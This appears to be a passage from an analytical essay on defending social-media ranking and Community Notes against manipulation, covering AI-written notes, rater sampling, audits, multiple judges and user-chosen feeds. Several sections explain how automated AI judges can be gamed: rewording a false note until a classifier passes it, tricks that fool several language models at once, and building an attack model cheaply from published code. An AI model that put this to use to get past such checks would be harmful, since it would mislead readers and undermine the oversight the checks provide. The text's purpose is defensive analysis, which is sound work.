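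In its newest defence, X asks a sample of volunteers to rate a note and computes a separate score from their ratings. If this score differs too much from the score based on everyone's ratings, the note can't become Helpful. An attacker can choose which note to rate but not whom X asks. If X asked 1 per cent of volunteers, the attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would cost around $3,000 per note. That would deter a prankster but not a well-funded campaign in the week before an election.

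Giving more influence to better raters might also help. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the algorithm gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. They propose a version that also accounts for the quality of each rater's judgment.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to connect AI systems that propose notes, but human volunteers still decide which notes appear. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran such a system from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared the 1,614 notes it wrote with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

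People on the left, on the right and in the centre all rated the AI notes higher on average than the human notes. The advantage was about 10 percentage points among centrists and smaller towards the extremes, especially on the right. Raters also described the AI notes as neutral and well sourced more often. Yet only 13 per cent of the AI notes earned Helpful status, compared with 18 per cent of the human notes, probably because of timing. X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

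AI systems now write most of the notes that people see. X's own system, the Community Writer, uses Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok trained on past notes. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it produced 52 per cent of all Helpful notes while using only 22 per cent of volunteers' ratings. The daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86 per cent in the year after X admitted AI writers. Notes probably also arrive sooner, because the Community Writer was first 60 per cent of the time when it and someone else both proposed a note on a post.

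DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, puts the figure for September at 55 per cent, all from six accounts that X operates. X had created Community Notes so that users, not the company, would decide what was misleading. Volunteers can still reject any note, but they can only approve notes that have been written, so X's choice of posts now shapes much of what gets corrected. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X also introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts these notes, then revises them in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions.

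X's rules may also steer AI writers away from the subjects that most need notes. A writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that become Helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500. Notes that remain undecided because raters disagree lower the rate once they have ten ratings. An AI writer that wrote mostly about disputed election claims would therefore lose much of its quota, even if its notes were accurate.

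### Predicting approval from the text

A feed has to rank a post within seconds, and most posts never get ten ratings from volunteers. A platform might therefore train a model on past votes and rank each post by the approval the model predicts from both sides. The Diverse Approval algorithm in the trial described earlier did something similar with GPT-4o-mini.

X already predicts whether volunteers will approve of a note, but it uses the prediction only to choose which notes to show them. Its Community Writer drafts up to three notes with each of two models, and a small classifier selects the draft from each model that it rates most likely to be found helpful. Other models then check the selected drafts for reasons to reject them. In June 2026, the system drafted notes about 240,000 times, and roughly 3,600 notes were rated Helpful. If a prediction is wrong, volunteers can still vote the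 note down.

X lets AI writers send a draft to its classifier and see the score before submitting it. That is harmless while people decide by vote. If the score replaced the vote, a manipulator would no longer need any accounts and could reword a false note until it passed, as Kaneko's system did with research papers.

The model that Selvam and colleagues built for their simulated attack predicted a note's eventual score fairly well from the note's words alone, without using the post or any linked page. This shows another weakness, since a model can evidently learn what approved notes sound like without learning whether they are true. Volunteers don't always check the links either, but some do, and any of them may know something about the subject that isn't in the text.

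Predicted approval also repeats old votes, including any bias against a dialect or a subject.

A compromise is to predict the result from the first few real votes. The Community Writer checks the ratings of its notes every minute and deletes those that seem sure to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it might let a hostile group that rates quickly remove a note before most raters see it.

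### Track records

A platform could judge posts partly by the author's past accuracy, so that authors who make false claims now reach fewer readers later. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, outlines one way to measure this. Its proposed reliability tracker would collect a public figure's statements, sample the claims, and use a language model to check whether the facts were right, the predictions came true and the promises were kept. A full assessment might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, which is affordable when the person assessed has a large audience.

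The threat of reduced reach deters only authors who already have a sizable audience. Suppose that a false claim would bring 50,000 extra readers, and that the platform catches half of such claims and halves the author's reach for 30 days each time. A columnist with 10,000 readers a day would lose 150,000 readers if caught. The expected loss is therefore 75,000, which is more than the columnist would gain by lying. A new account with 100 readers a day has an expected loss of only 750.

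The platform could give new accounts little reach until they had built a clean record, but then few people would see a post from an honest newcomer, such as a resident who joined to report a flood. A liar could also get around the rule by buying an old account. If an account with a clean record and 10,000 daily readers sells for $200, the liar risks only that amount.

Community Notes scores its own volunteers on their track records. According to *Contributor scores*, a 2024 copy of X's documentation, an author's score is the share of their notes rated helpful minus five times the share rated not helpful. Someone with 20 notes, four rated helpful and one rated not helpful, gets 0.20 − 5 × 0.05 = −0.05, which is below the minimum of 0 for taking part in the second round of scoring. The heavy penalty discourages careless notes, but it also discourages notes on subjects where opinion might turn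 against the author.

A rater's record is only as reliable as the results it is checked against. X's code also removes raters whose votes disagree with the final result more than a third of the time. In Truong and colleagues' simulation, this filter worked well until about 12 per cent of raters were voting down every helpful note. Above that share, these raters changed the final results, so their votes matched and the filter stopped removing them.

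Authors can also protect their track records without becoming more honest. Forethought worries that they might say only dull, safe things or delete claims that turned out to be wrong. It suggests tracking who says interesting things and who deletes posts. Neither measure would affect the council candidate, whose figures are always correct.

### Random audits with penalties

Wording that fools a model may not fool a person, so a platform could have reviewers read a random sample of posts and penalise authors whose posts the model scored far better than they deserved. As with X's sampling of raters, a manipulator who knows exactly how the system works still can't tell which posts will be reviewed.

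The penalty has to grow as audits become rarer:

Minimum penalty = gain from a misleading post / chance that reviewers audit and catch it

Suppose a misleading post gains its author 10,000 readers and reviewers catch every misleading post they audit. A thousand full-time reviewers spending ten minutes on each post could audit about 50,000 a day. If there were 500 million posts a day, each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being audited, and the penalty would have to be 100 million readers to offset the gain. Hardly any author has that many. If the platform audited only the million most-viewed posts, the chance would be 1 in 20 and the penalty would only have to be 200,000 readers.

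The main objection is that reviewers' mistakes would harm honest authors. If reviewers wrongly condemned 5 per cent of the honest posts they audited, an honest author with one widely read post a day would lose 200,000 readers nearly once a year. The error rate could easily be higher on political posts, since the fact-checkers in the Grok study agreed only 59 per cent of the time. Requiring three reviewers to agree and allowing appeals would reduce the harm but make each audit more expensive, so the platform could do fewer.

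### Several judges

If three judges make independent mistakes and a reworded post has a 30 per cent chance of fooling each one, it has a 22 per cent chance of fooling at least two and less than a 3 per cent chance of fooling all three. A platform that required all three to approve a post would be much harder to game, but it would also reject more good posts. If each judge wrongly rejected 5 per cent of good posts, the three together would reject 14 per cent.

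Using language models from different companies doesn't give this much protection, because they share many weaknesses and a rewording that works on one often works on others. Asking the same model repeatedly gives even less, because it reduces random variation but leaves any consistent error in place. The Community Writer does this with some of its checking models, taking five samples from each.

Judges that use different evidence are more likely to be independent. One of the Community Writer's checks uses screenshots of the post and of every page the note cites. If the note claims that a photo is old, the cited page must contain the same photo, however persuasive the note's wording is. For ranking, a platform could combine a model that reads the post, a search for evidence and votes from both sides. But most new posts have no votes and little evidence, so their ranking would depend on the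 model alone.

### Secret or changing criteria

X keeps its instructions to Grok secret but publishes the code of Community Notes and, after 48 hours, the ratings. This openness allowed Selvam and colleagues to build the model for their attack for at most $20 in computing fees, and a real attacker could do the same. But it also allowed researchers from Stanford to find the weakness with X's team and help design a defence. If the system had been secret, an attacker could still have experimented with fake accounts, but outsiders would have had much less chance of warning X.

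A platform can instead publish its criteria but make it unpredictable which one it will apply. It might announce that it checks whether sources support a post's claims, whether the post describes opponents fairly, and whether it blames a group for what individuals did, then apply one of these checks to each post at random. An author who faked a single quality would fail most of the time. Forethought similarly recommends occasionally changing the methods used to evaluate AI systems, so that developers can't train for one particular test.

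The objection is that two equally good posts could get different scores on the same day because the platform applied different checks, which would be unfair to their authors. An author whose score fell would also find it hard to tell whether the post or the checks had changed.

### Criteria chosen by the user

On Bluesky, a smaller social network, users can build and share feeds, and tens of thousands are available. If every user ranked posts by different criteria, an author who gamed one feed would gain few readers.

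People often struggle to say what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), Popowski, Wu and colleagues had 400 people write a description of their ideal Bluesky feed. A language model then interviewed some of them about details they had overlooked, such as how much sarcasm to allow. Of those interviewed, 48 per cent preferred the feed built from the interview, 29 per cent preferred the one built from their own description, and the rest had no preference. Participants who received written guidance instead of an interview were about evenly split.

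Mistakes in such feeds are easier to find and correct. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) gave small groups of people controls inside a Bluesky feed, including a visible list of their preferences. Ten people compared three versions, and seven of them saw the system misinterpret why they had reacted to a post. Their experience depended more on whether they could check and correct the result than on how many controls they had.

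Two things weaken the protection against gaming. Most users may never change the default, in which case authors will write for it. And if one language model applies everyone's criteria, a trick that fools the model will work in every feed. Even without gaming, the activist's followers can choose a feed that ranks his posts first, which is a more basic objection for anyone who hopes to limit demagoguery.

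### Showing the judgment to readers

A platform could show the model's judgment beside a post without changing the order of the feed. Forethought calls one version rhetoric highlighting. Software would split a text into claims, retrieve the sources it cites, look for problems such as selective quotation or loaded language, and underline the most serious ones. A reader could hover over a phrase for a one-line explanation or click for the evidence. Writers could run the same tool before publishing. The reliability tracker would similarly show a warning beside people whose past claims had often been wrong.

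Forethought estimates that checking an hour's reading would take 3 million tokens, which cost at least $1 at 2025 prices. A platform would need to analyse each post only once for all its readers, so the cost per reader would be small for widely read posts.

A wrong label does less damage than a wrong demotion because readers can check the label against the post. If the software underlined "disgrace" in the tenant's post and called it loaded language, readers would also see that two people had died after the council ignored three warnings, and many would decide the word was fair. The tenant could also see the label and object. Outsiders could collect thousands of labels and count the errors for each political side, which they can't do with hidden scores.

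Suppose 10,000 people would normally read a post, and demoting it would reduce that number by 7,000. If the platform labels the post instead, all 10,000 people still see it, and 1,000 of them read the label. If the label is wrong, 500 of those who read it reject it and it misleads the other 500. If the label is right, 800 accept it.

| Treatment | Readers affected when the model is wrong | Readers affected when it is right |
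|---|---|---|
| Demotion | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Label | 500 | 800 |

The label has a better ratio of benefit to harm, because readers correct some of its mistakes, but it loses almost nine-tenths of the benefit. Forethought expects most people would never look up published ratings of AI systems, even good ones, but hopes journalists and other influential readers would. Readers may be no more likely to look up the record of a politician they like.

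Community Notes suggests that labels can work better than this when readers don't have to click. A note appears in full under the post and explains what is wrong with it. A study cited by Miller and colleagues found that people trust such notes more than general warnings about misinformation. Reposts drop by 46 per cent after a note is added, and a faint underline that needs a click would probably reduce them less.

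Labels can be gamed as well. An author who runs a draft through the public tool can remove every phrase it underlines, and readers may assume that an unmarked post is sound. Forethought also expects people with poor ratings to attack the tool as unreliable, or to set up rival tools that rate them well. The activist could tell his followers that a label proves the platform is on the newcomers' side. His followers already have the least reason to open the label, and they are the people most likely to act on his post.
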